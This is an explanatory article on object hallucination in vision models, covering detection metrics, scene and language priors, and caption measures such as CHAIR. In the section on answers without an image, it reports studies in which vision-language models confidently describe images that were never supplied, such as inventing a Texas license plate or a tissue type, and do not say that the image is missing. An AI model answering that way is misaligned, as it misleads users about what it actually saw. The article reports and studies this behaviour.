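# Hallucinated objects in computer vision, and what uncertainty estimates can do about them

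## What vision models report, and what counts as a hallucinated object

Object hallucination is an error in which a computer vision model reports an object that is not in the image. For example, a captioning model describes a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench when the photograph contains no bench, or a detector draws a box where a bicycle's missing front wheel would be. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) named the error in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, a study of models that write captions for photographs. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, showed it in object detectors, which find and locate things in a picture. They were interested in automatic inspection, where someone has to check again if a detector overlooks a part, but an incomplete product goes out to a customer if it reports a missing part as present.

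Whether an output contains this error depends partly on the type of output, which differs between the common kinds of vision model.

### What the models output

A classifier takes a whole image and returns one score for each label on a fixed list. In the most common design, the network computes a raw number z for every label and turns these numbers into scores with the softmax formula, p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all labels. The scores always add up to 1, even when the photograph shows none of the labeled objects. A multi-label classifier instead converts each raw number separately, as 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so any number of labels can score high, including none. Kayhan and colleagues trained a multi-label classifier on photographs of bicycles, with a label for each of 22 parts. Neither design gives a location, so a score of 0.9 for "saddle" means only that there is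 a saddle somewhere in the picture.

An object detector also reports each object's location. *Feedback-Enhanced Hallucination-Resistant Vision-Language Model for Real-Time Scene Understanding* (2025) writes the output of YOLOv5, a popular detector, as a list of triples (b, c, p), where b is a box with a position, width and height, c is a class label from a fixed list, and p is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw list is far longer than the one a user sees, because the network scores candidate boxes at thousands of positions and sizes, and several neighbouring candidates usually score high on the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box with the same label that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains until it has gone through the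 list. The overlap limit affects how many duplicates survive. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolkit for sorting detectors' errors, found the most duplicate boxes in a model called FCOS, which sets the limit at 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5.

Finally, the system keeps only detections with p ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen by whoever runs it. A detector can also be used as a classifier. *DASH* (2025), a pipeline that searches for systematic hallucinations, takes the highest score over all boxes for an object as the probability that the image contains it.

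A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question, and answers in text. It produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. The software picks one token, which may not be the most probable one, appends it to the answer and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected answers from five models at a temperature of 0.7 with five random seeds, so a model could give five different answers to the same question about the same picture.

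This output has probabilities for tokens, but no boxes or object scores. If the model writes "dog" with probability 0.6, the other 0.4 may have gone to "puppy", which would have been just as true, or to "cat". Studies of hallucination in text therefore examine the words that name objects. *HaloProbe* (2026), for instance, classifies tokens that mention objects as correct or hallucinated.

### Matching detections to real objects

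There is a standard procedure for deciding which of a detector's outputs are right. Suppose a street photograph shows three pedestrians and a fire hydrant, and annotators have drawn a box around each. After non-maximum suppression, a detector outputs five boxes, all labelled "person".

The procedure measures how well two boxes agree by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU can be low even when the predicted box covers much of the object. For example, if a pedestrian's annotated box is 50 pixels wide and 160 high, and a predicted box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap by 40 × 160 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 9,600, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 25 pixels off, it still covers half of the annotated box, but the IoU falls to 4,000 / 12,000 = 0.33.

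A detection is a true positive if it has the same label as an annotated object and an IoU with it above some limit, usually 0.5. Each annotated object can match only one detection. Every detection without a match is a false positive, and every annotated object without a match is a missed object, or false negative. In order of score, the five detections come out like this:

| Score | Where the box lies | IoU with the nearest annotated person | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
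|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first pedestrian | 0.85 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 0.85 | bare pavement | 0 | false positive | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 0.75 | second pedestrian | 0.67 | true positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.60 | fire hydrant | 0 | false positive | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.40 | half of the third pedestrian | 0.33 | false positive | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

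Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found, TP / N, where N is 3 here. Both depend on the threshold. At τ = 0.9 only the top row remains, so precision is 1 and recall is one third. At τ = 0.7 the top three rows remain, and both figures are two thirds. No threshold removes the false person on the bare pavement while keeping the second pedestrian, because the false detection has the higher score.

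Average precision summarizes the whole table as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The curve uses, for each level of recall, the best precision the detector reaches at that level or a higher one. In the example, this is 1.00 over the first third of the recall axis, 0.67 over the second, and 0 over the last, which the detector never reaches. The average precision is therefore (1.00 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.56. Researchers compute this for each class over all the images in a test set, then take the mean over the classes. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with annotations for 80 kinds of object, they also average over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. At a limit of 0.75, the second pedestrian in the example would count as a false positive rather than a true one.

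Average precision is a poor measure of hallucinated objects. If the detection on the bare pavement had scored 0.30, it would have dropped to the bottom of the table and the average precision would have been 0.67, the same as if the detector had never produced the box. A hundred more such boxes with low scores would not change the figure either. Kayhan and colleagues think this is why researchers had largely ignored the problem. Averaging over strict IoU limits makes average precision even less sensitive to hallucinated objects. Bolya and colleagues measured how much deleting all detections on empty background would raise the average precision of the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO. The gain was 4.1 points at an IoU limit of 0.5 but only 0.3 points at 0.9, where nearly all of the loss came from slightly misplaced boxes.

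### The definition and its neighbours

A hallucinated object is an object or label that a model reports although nothing of that kind is in the image. In principle, we can check a classifier's label or a piece of text by looking for that kind of thing anywhere in the image. A detector also reports a location, so it can hallucinate an object even when the image contains others of the same kind. For example, it may put a box labeled "person" on bare pavement in a photograph that has people elsewhere. A detection therefore counts as a hallucinated object if the image contains nothing of the reported kind, or if the box lies where there is no object of any kind. Bolya and colleagues call the second case "background error" and define it as an IoU of at most 0.1 with every annotated object.

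The other false positives in the street are different kinds of error. The box on the third pedestrian is badly placed, but the person is real. If non-maximum suppression had left a second box on the first pedestrian, that box would have been a duplicate detection of a real person. Bolya and colleagues have a separate category for each error, and they count a box as badly placed when its IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5.

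The hydrant is harder to classify. The detector found a real object but labelled it a person. Since there are people elsewhere in the picture, the statement "this image contains a person" is still true, and the error is only a wrong label. In an empty street, the same mistake would also produce a hallucinated person, because the model would be reporting a kind of thing that the picture does not contain. Rohrbach and colleagues make the same distinction when they list visual misclassification among the likely causes of hallucination. It is admittedly odd that the classification of a mistake about a hydrant should depend on whether there are pedestrians across the road. For a driver approaching the hydrant, it makes more sense to ask only what is at the reported place.

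The sorting by Bolya and colleagues can put similar mistakes in different categories because it depends on the list of labels. COCO includes fire hydrants, so a hydrant reported as a person is a classification error. Mailboxes are not on the list and so have no annotated boxes, which makes a mailbox reported as a person a background error, even though the two mistakes may have the same cause.

Some detections only look false. A false positive is a detection that matches no annotated object, and annotators overlook things. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and traced 50 of them to bad annotations, such as a tray of donuts on which only some had boxes. They also found that background error shrinks as annotation gets denser. It dominates on Pascal VOC, which is older and more sparsely annotated, and almost vanishes on Cityscapes and LVIS,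 where annotators marked far more objects. Missing annotations can therefore make the count of unmatched boxes exceed the number of hallucinated objects, sometimes by a lot.

COCO has a label for dining tables but not for coffee tables, so a caption that correctly mentions a table can look like a hallucination if it is checked only against the labels. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore counted an object as present if it appeared in either the labels or a caption that a person had written for the photograph. Using only one of these sources raised the apparent hallucination rate. *Feedback-Enhanced Hallucination-Resistant Vision-Language Model for Real-Time Scene Understanding* counts a description as hallucinated when it mentions something missing from the detector's filtered output. This is a worse reference, because if the detector wrongly reports a person on bare pavement, a description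 that repeats the error counts as faithful.

Text can also be wrong about objects that are in the image, such as by describing a red car as blue or a cup under the table as on top of it. The older literature sorts hallucinations in text into errors of object, attribute and relation. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly separates "perceptual" hallucinations, about content not in the image, from "semantic" ones, about the properties, relations or meaning of what is visible. Mickus and colleagues call the two "invention" and "mischaracterization", and add separate labels for misread text and wrong counts. Only invention can involve a hallucinated object in the sense used here, and that category also covers invented properties and events.

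It is not always easy to tell an absent object from a misdescribed one. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, the question asks in French what the black sheep is doing, and the model answers that it is grazing. All three annotators marked the words for "black sheep" as an invention, but a model that had sorted the answers beforehand had put this one under mischaracterization. The error could count as an absent animal or as an animal of the wrong colour, depending on how finely one divides things into kinds, and the definition leaves that open. In practice, the label list settles the question for a detector, but somebody has to decide it for free text.

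### Hard cases

A person on a poster is in the image in the sense that part of the image has the shape of a person. Bolya and colleagues raise the same question about mannequins, action figures and a sculpture of a cat, and treat these as ambiguous annotations. The people who checked the *DASH* pipeline instead counted it as an error when the object detector did not recognise cartoon mice and plush mice as mice. Both conventions are defensible. Labelling the poster as a person is useful to someone searching a photo library for pictures of people, but a car that brakes for the poster has responded to a person who does not exist. A vision-language model can avoid this problem by writing "a poster of a man", but most detectors have no label for a picture of a person.

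When a model detects a reflection in a shop window, the person is real but is not where the box is, and may not otherwise be in the frame. A program that counts people in the street will count some of them twice, and detecting a pedestrian behind the glass is not useful for driving a car. But if the question is whether anybody is in the building, a reflection is good evidence that somebody is. Whether the detection counts as a hallucination therefore depends on whether the user needs to know where the object is or only that there is one.

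The saddle under a plastic bag comes from the bicycle photographs of Kayhan and colleagues. Their annotators labelled every part as intact, damaged, absent, or occluded, meaning partly or completely hidden. To test for hallucination, the researchers merged absent and occluded parts into one group, "missing", so a detector that reports the saddle under the bag counts as having hallucinated it. Absent parts make up 19.5% of the data and occluded parts 14%, so about two fifths of the "missing" parts are probably on the bicycle, and some of them are partly visible. The organisers of a later competition on the same photographs, described in *VIPriors 2* (2022), counted occluded parts among those a detector should find, so the same detection of the saddle would be correct there.

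*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an object hallucination intrinsic if the object is definitely not in the image, and extrinsic if nobody can verify from the image whether it is there. Extrinsic cases can arise because an object is covered or because a photograph can't settle its label, as with "Kai yang", a Thai chicken dish in the *DASH* data that was hard to tell from other dishes on sight. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark unverifiable statements as hallucinations, but not those the model had hedged with words like "it looks like". That rule seems right for someone who has to vouch for the covered saddle from the photograph, though an owner listing the bicycle's parts might prefer the guess. If "in the image" means visible in the image, a model that reports a completely covered saddle has hallucinated it, even though the bicycle does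 have one.

When a security system reports a bag of chips as a gun, the gun is a hallucinated object, because there is no gun anywhere in the picture. The error is also a wrong label on a real object. That description helps an engineer trying to repair the detector, because it suggests collecting more training images of things people carry in their hands. The people who receive the alert need to know only that there was no gun, whatever caused the error.

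Finally, a model may describe an image that nobody supplied, for instance because an upload failed. Read literally, the definition counts every object in such a description as hallucinated, since there is no image to contain it. But counting invented objects would miss the main error, which is that the model answers as if it had an image instead of telling the user that none arrived. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat this case separately in *Mirage*. They define a hallucination as ungrounded detail added within a valid frame, such as an extra object in a real photograph, and a "mirage" as a false frame created by describing an input that does not exist.

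The same behaviour can occur with an image present, and then it is harder to detect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) puts each question to a model twice, once with the image and once without, and compares the two answers to label the one given with the image as mirage-like or not. A mirage-like answer can still be true. For example, a model might report a fork beside the plate merely because forks usually lie beside plates. If there is a fork there, the model has not hallucinated an object, since the definition concerns whether the object is in the picture, regardless of why the model reported it.

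### Rival words

*Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) notes that "hallucination" has no universal definition, and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* finds the published definitions inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. In computer vision, the word used to describe the useful practice of filling in plausible detail in a blurred photograph of a face. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experience. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false details without recognizing that they are false. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text-only models, but think "hallucination" suits speech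 recognition better, because the system converts a signal and can output words that nobody spoke. The same reasoning would apply to a model that converts pixels into boxes. The meaning of "confabulation" is also disputed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with the random seed, while *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a work on the philosophy of memory, argues that a confabulation can be true. "Illusion" fits some errors better. *HallusionBench* (2023) uses it for visual input that a model misinterprets, and "language hallucination" for conclusions drawn without visual input. In those terms, the hydrant reported as a person and the bag of chips reported as a gun are both illusions, although anyone acting on the second alert would still be looking for a gun that is not there.

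## Why models report objects that are absent

The relevant part of an image is often blurred, dark or half covered. People then use the surroundings to judge what is there, and so do vision models. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, notes that context helps people recognise objects faster and more accurately, even when they see only part of one, and that a detector can use it to skip regions where an object is unlikely to be. But learning what usually appears together can also lead a model to report an object that is absent. This expectation can come from the rest of the image or, in a model that answers in text, from the question and the words already written. Objects unlike anything in the training data are a separate cause of false reports.

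### Expectation from the scene

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism probabilistically in *ORIC*, a test of object recognition in misleading scenes. A model that answers "Is there a ball in this picture?" has evidence from the region where the ball would be and from the scene around it. If the region is unclear, the scene determines the answer.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make. If the two sources are independent once we know whether there is a ball, then

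odds of a ball, given everything = odds of a ball, given the scene × L,

where L is how many times more likely the pixels in the region are with a ball there than without one. Suppose 80% of the baseball fields in the training photographs have a ball on them, so the odds are 4 to 1, and a pale smudge on the grass is half as likely with a ball there as without, so L = 0.5. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If only 2% of street photographs contain a ball, the same smudge in a street gives a probability of about 1%. A model that has to answer yes or no will report a ball on the field and none in the street.

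This reasoning can be sound. If the 80% also holds for new photographs, two thirds of those answers will be right and the other third will report balls that aren't there. The share of wrong answers grows if most of the new fields are empty, or if the model relies too heavily on the scene. Li and colleagues add that a scoring rule that rewards guessing over abstaining pushes models towards relying on the scene.

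A detector learns to score boxes through training, which adjusts the network until its scores fit the labelled photographs. The score for a box usually depends on pixels outside the box as well as inside it. If wheels regularly appear below handlebars in those photographs, handlebars can raise the score for a wheel.

### Missing bicycle parts

Kayhan and colleagues demonstrated this early on with DelftBikes, their collection of 10,000 photographs of single bicycles. Annotators drew a box around each of 22 parts, or where the part would most likely have been if it was absent. The bicycles stand in such similar poses that the average boxes form the outline of a bicycle. The researchers trained three detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only parts that were present, and tested them on the other 2,000. They counted how many missing parts each detector reported.

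| Detector | Missing parts reported, IoU at least 0.5 | Missing parts reported, IoU at least 0.1 | Missing parts reported, any position | Present parts reported, any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 14% | 28% | 32% | 92% |
| RetinaNet | about 20% | 62% | 79% | 99% |
| YOLOv3 | about 20% | 64% | 77% | 95% |

Since average precision hides such errors, Kayhan and colleagues proposed a score in which a hallucinated part costs more than an overlooked one:

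F_vv = (1 + β²) × R_P × (1 − R_M) / (β² × (1 − R_M) + R_P)

R_P is the share of present parts that the detector finds, R_M is the share of missing parts that it reports, and β is 0.1, chosen to give a hallucinated part ten times the weight of a missed one. Faster R-CNN found 83% of the present parts at an IoU of 0.5 and reported 28% of the missing ones at an IoU of 0.1, so its F_vv is (1.01 × 0.83 × 0.72) / (0.01 × 0.72 + 0.83) = 0.604 / 0.837 = 0.72. RetinaNet scored 0.38 and YOLOv3 0.36, although RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had similar average precision. In practice, the formula penalizes hallucinated parts far more than ten to one. If Faster R-CNN had found only half as many of the present parts, its score would still have been 0.71. For any detector that finds a reasonable share of the present parts, F_vv is approximately 1 − R_M.

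Some of the reports were probably reasonable inferences, since about 42% of the "missing" parts are covered rather than absent. Covered parts could account for all of Faster R-CNN's 32%, but not for all of RetinaNet's 79%. Even if RetinaNet reported every covered part, it must also have reported roughly 64% of the absent ones.

The gap between the detectors is harder to interpret because Kayhan and colleagues give no confidence threshold for these figures. RetinaNet also reported nearly all of the present parts, so it may have output more low-scoring boxes of every kind. If so, a stricter threshold would have brought it closer to Faster R-CNN. Kayhan and colleagues' multi-label classifier, which draws no boxes, reported 91% of present parts and 32% of missing ones, almost the same as Faster R-CNN.

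The experiment also doesn't show what the detectors relied on. A front wheel in DelftBikes has a usual place relative to the rest of the bicycle and a usual place in the photograph, and a network could learn either. Kayhan and colleagues left the study of context to future work. An inspector needs to know where a part belongs and, separately, whether it is there. For this reason, *Seeing What Is Not There* (2017), which uses surroundings to find places where an object is missing, rejects models that combine the two kinds of information.

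### Removing the object or changing the scene

The most direct test of the scene's influence is to paint out the object and change nothing else. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) did this with photographs of harbour seals. When software replaced a seal with plausible ice, the YOLOv9 detector nearly always stopped reporting it. The detector still reported a seal in 10 of the 20 pictures where the software had put a convincing boat in the seal's place, but there it mistook the boat's appearance for a seal's rather than inferring a seal from the scene. The results may differ from those for bicycles because the scene predicts a seal's position less exactly, since a seal can lie almost anywhere on the ice while a bicycle's front wheel can be in only one place.

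Most other studies keep the object and change what surrounds it. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) found that the output of classification and segmentation models changes significantly when software removes neighbouring objects. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects from COCO photographs onto other backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. In pictures with a single object, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false positives fell by 33% to 61%. An unfamiliar scene therefore mainly makes detectors overlook things. We can learn little from this about the missing wheel, because every test picture still contained its object. The researchers also chose backgrounds free of other detectable things, which in itself leaves less to mistake for an object.

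Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to the training data in *Stranger Things*. They compared how well models recognise an object beside COCO objects that it appears with more often than chance would predict, and beside those it appears with less often. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower for the unusual pairings, and OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs, had a larger gap than CLIP, trained on 400 million. They also generated pictures of combinations that never occur in COCO's training images. People named 98.3% of the target objects when these appeared alone and 97.3% when they appeared in the new combinations, whereas a classifier built on the DINOv3 network fell from 98% to 67%.

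The researchers then pasted objects into the training pictures. On the combinations that never occur, the classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 62.6 to 95.0 when the added objects were chosen at random, and to 96.1 when the choice favoured objects unlikely to appear together. This is good evidence that the errors come from which objects appear together in training. The change helped less on real photographs, where the gap between usual and unusual combinations shrank from 5.5 points to 3.9.

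Li and colleagues tested whether models report objects that a scene suggests but the picture lacks. For each photograph, they found a similar one and used CLIP, which measures how well an image and a text match, to pick absent objects that would fit the scene. They asked 1,000 questions about these objects and another 1,000 about objects that were present but unexpected. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, wrongly reported 44.9% of the absent objects at a threshold of 0.25. OWLv2, a detector of the same type, wrongly reported 18.6%, and the vision-language model GPT-5 wrongly reported 11.4%. Grounding DINO also found the most present objects, 91.7%, so its threshold was lenient, letting through more correct reports as well as more false ones.

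In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues kept 50 pictures and their correct answers fixed and changed only the object in the question. The F1 scores of four vision-language models fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60. Some of the errors are probably cases of the models mistaking one object for another, because choosing objects by their match with a similar image tends to favour lookalikes. For a picture of a cow, for example, the new question was whether there is a sheep, which suits the scene but also looks rather like a cow.

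A model's own guess about the scene can also mislead it. *EyeQ* (2026) asks vision-language models to name objects from their reflection in a person's eye. It reports that most of the objects wrongly named in a kitchen were typical of an office, and suggests that one such label shifted the model's guess about the room and biased its later answers. Giving the model correct information about the scene reduced hallucinations and wrong labels. In the best kitchen trial, the model then found seven objects instead of five, including a fridge it had missed before.

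### Expectation from language

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, to a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Based on text alone, the next word after "the table is set with a fork and a" is probably "knife", whether or not the image shows one. The image should correct these probabilities at each step, but if it is unclear, or the phrase is very common, the model can still write "knife" when there is none. One such error can lead to others, as when a model hallucinates a table and then adds chairs.

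In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It gave the number of dwarfs as seven, both with and without the picture.

Researchers tested whether the vision half or the language half of LLaVA-1.5 is mainly responsible for its errors about objects. They took yes-or-no questions about objects that the model had answered wrongly, and checked whether its vision encoder alone could tell if the image matched the phrase "a photo of" that object. The encoder was right in 83% of cases, so they concluded that the language half is mainly responsible.

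Their other figures weaken this conclusion. The encoder's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If "present" is the positive answer, as is usual, these numbers imply that in about 82% of the cases, the object was in the picture and LLaVA had overlooked it. An encoder that always answered "present" would have done almost as well. In the remaining cases, where LLaVA had reported an absent object, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. This suggests that when LLaVA hallucinates an object, the encoder often makes the same mistake.

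Ren and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. Before the software picks each word, their method compares the raw number z for every candidate word with and without the image, and uses

z(adjusted) = z(with image) + α × (z(with image) − z(text only)).

Suppose "whale" scores 2.0 with the image and 2.4 without it, while "bear" scores 1.8 with the image and 0.6 without it. The model would ordinarily choose "whale". With α = 1, "whale" drops to 1.6 and "bear" rises to 3.0, because the image raises the score for "bear" but lowers it for "whale". The full method, which varies α from word to word, raised accuracy on questions about object presence by up to 6.45 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 for Qwen-VL. This improvement suggests that language contributed to the errors, since subtracting its influence should not have helped otherwise. *Revisit What You See* (2025) supports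 this with its finding that objects in the picture received more probability on average than hallucinated ones, and that removing the image reversed the order.

Another explanation is that models hallucinate because they neglect the image. Researchers test this by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each part of its input. *IKOD* (2025) found that hallucinated objects come later in captions than real ones in all eight models it examined, with 0.1% to 9.7% less attention on the image. But attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, so later words get less of it whether or not the objects they name are present. When *HaloProbe* accounted for a word's position and whether the object had already been mentioned, the difference largely disappeared. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also found comparable attention for real and hallucinated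 objects in LLaVA-1.5, so a model can evidently draw on the right part of the image and still name the wrong object. The paper concluded that too little attention is not the cause.

### Answers without an image

Leaving out the image shows what a model produces from language alone. Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their test, Phantom-0, asks ten open questions about missing images in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to handwriting. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

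The "mirage rate" is the share of answers, as judged by GPT-5, that neither mention the missing image nor express uncertainty. When the researchers sent only the questions, the models averaged over 60% across the categories. Adding a type of instruction common in evaluations, which told the model to base its statements "on the visual evidence in the data", raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised it sharply. The companies' chat applications detected the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt mentioned an attachment. The judge did not check whether an answer described anything visible, so a vague but confident reply also counted as a mirage.

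The expectations a model learns from text do not always favour ordinary answers. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a medical image that they said was attached but was not, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and the frequent diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. One likely reason is that people write about medical images mostly when they show disease.

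The researchers also ran four of the models on six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, though this includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, for instance, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without images and 76% with them, a ratio of 63%, but guessing at random among four options would get 25% right. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It beat the large models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same test. Much of this success comes from how people design such tests.

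When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three tests they tried than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. They suspect that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the answers and did not examine the models' inner workings.

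To fix the tests, they propose B-Clean, which runs every model under comparison without images and deletes each question that at least one of them gets right. It then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

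B-Clean also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models chose independently and at random among the five options in MicroVQA, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Every model guessed wrong on the remaining questions, so a model that often repeats its guess will score below the 20% expected from chance. The low scores are therefore poor measures of the models' general visual ability, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

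Testing a model without images shows what it can answer from language alone, but does not prove that it ignores an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues make the same point, and their results show that images matter. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them. To test whether a model's expectations can override an image, researchers have to supply an image that contradicts those expectations.

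### Images that contradict memory

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses optical illusions to test whether vision-language models answer from the image or from memory. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model trained on descriptions of the illusion can answer "the same size" without comparing the discs. The researchers therefore altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer reversed, for example by making the discs different sizes. They made the same changes to control pictures without the misleading surroundings. A model got credit only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?".

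Dividing the fall in accuracy on the illusions by the fall on the control pictures gives a ratio, R. For GPT-5 the falls were 87.3 and 44.3 points, so R = 1.97. Above 1, the familiar illusion made the change harder to report than it was in a plain picture. These are four of the 15 models tested:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
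| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 detected about half of the changes in the control pictures but only 0% to 5% of those in the illusions, however large the change. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides the image in GPT-5, that memory and perception compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and that the Qwen models mainly fail at perception. The conclusion about GPT-5 is the best supported. The low R of Qwen2.5-VL-3B is less informative because its accuracy starts at 22% and cannot fall very far. Even for GPT-5, memory is only part of the problem, because the model also missed about half of the changes in the control pictures.

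The questions concern size, colour and angle, so the study does not directly measure hallucinated objects. It does show that a model can be given the relevant evidence and still produce the answer that usually goes with such a picture, as LLaVA-1.5 did with the dwarfs. The results also give reason to doubt that more capable models will rely less on memory. GPT-5 had the highest R, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.30 and GPT-5 Mini at 1.24, while the smallest GPT-5 model had 0.12. These models all date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

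Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score rose 64 points on the altered pictures and fell 84 on the originals. A model that merely switched its usual answer from "the same" to "different" would show this pattern. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can detect the difference once the instruction suppresses its memory, but if it had begun to compare the discs, it should have done well on both sets of pictures. Only three small Qwen models improved on both.

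## Counting hallucinated objects

A count of hallucinated objects means little on its own, so researchers divide it by the number of objects the model mentioned, the number of questions they asked about absent objects, or the number of images. These rates can differ widely for the same model, and a model can lower some of them just by saying less.

### Objects in captions

The oldest of these measures is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues designed for models that describe a photograph in one sentence. It consists of two ratios:

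CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

A program finds the objects by making each word singular and looking it up in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 kinds of object. It counts "players" as "person", for example, but does not count "hot dog" as "dog". The program then checks whether each object appears in the photograph's labels or in the captions people wrote for it.

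Suppose a model describes a street photograph as "A man is riding a bicycle past a parked car. A dog is running beside him." The program finds a person, a bicycle, a car and a dog. If there is no dog in the photograph, one of the four objects is hallucinated and CHAIR_i is 1/4 = 0.25. One of the two sentences mentions the dog, so CHAIR_s is 1/2 = 0.5. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) counts whole captions instead of sentences, so CHAIR_s would be 1 here. The two versions agree on the one-sentence captions of 2018 but not on the paragraphs that newer models write. If the model had also invented a mailbox, none of these figures would change, because mailboxes are not among the 80 kinds.

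Rohrbach and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model. They also found that the usual measures of caption quality did not reflect the error. One of these, CIDEr, compares a caption with captions written by people. Training a model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

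CHAIR depends heavily on caption length. Li, Du and colleagues asked the model mPLUG-Owl to "generate a short caption of the image" and then to "provide a brief description of the given image". The second prompt made its captions nearly three times as long, and CHAIR_s rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. Some increase is inevitable because each additional object mentioned is another chance for error. If each mention has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that a caption contains a hallucination is 1 − 0.95³ = 14% with three mentions and 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% with twelve. CHAIR_i adjusts for the number of mentions, but it also doubled, from 14.8% to 30.2%, which fits the finding in *IKOD* that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. The model with the lowest scores, InstructBLIP, also wrote the shortest captions.

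CHAIR also wrongly treats every mention of an object as a claim that the object is there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, point out that "a bench for people to sit on" does not claim that there are any people. Neither does "no people are visible", and a model that writes "possibly a remote control" is only guessing. They collected about 25,000 mentions from the captions of five models and found that CHAIR counts about half of these non-claims as hallucinations. Using a language model as the judge instead of a word list gave about the same result.

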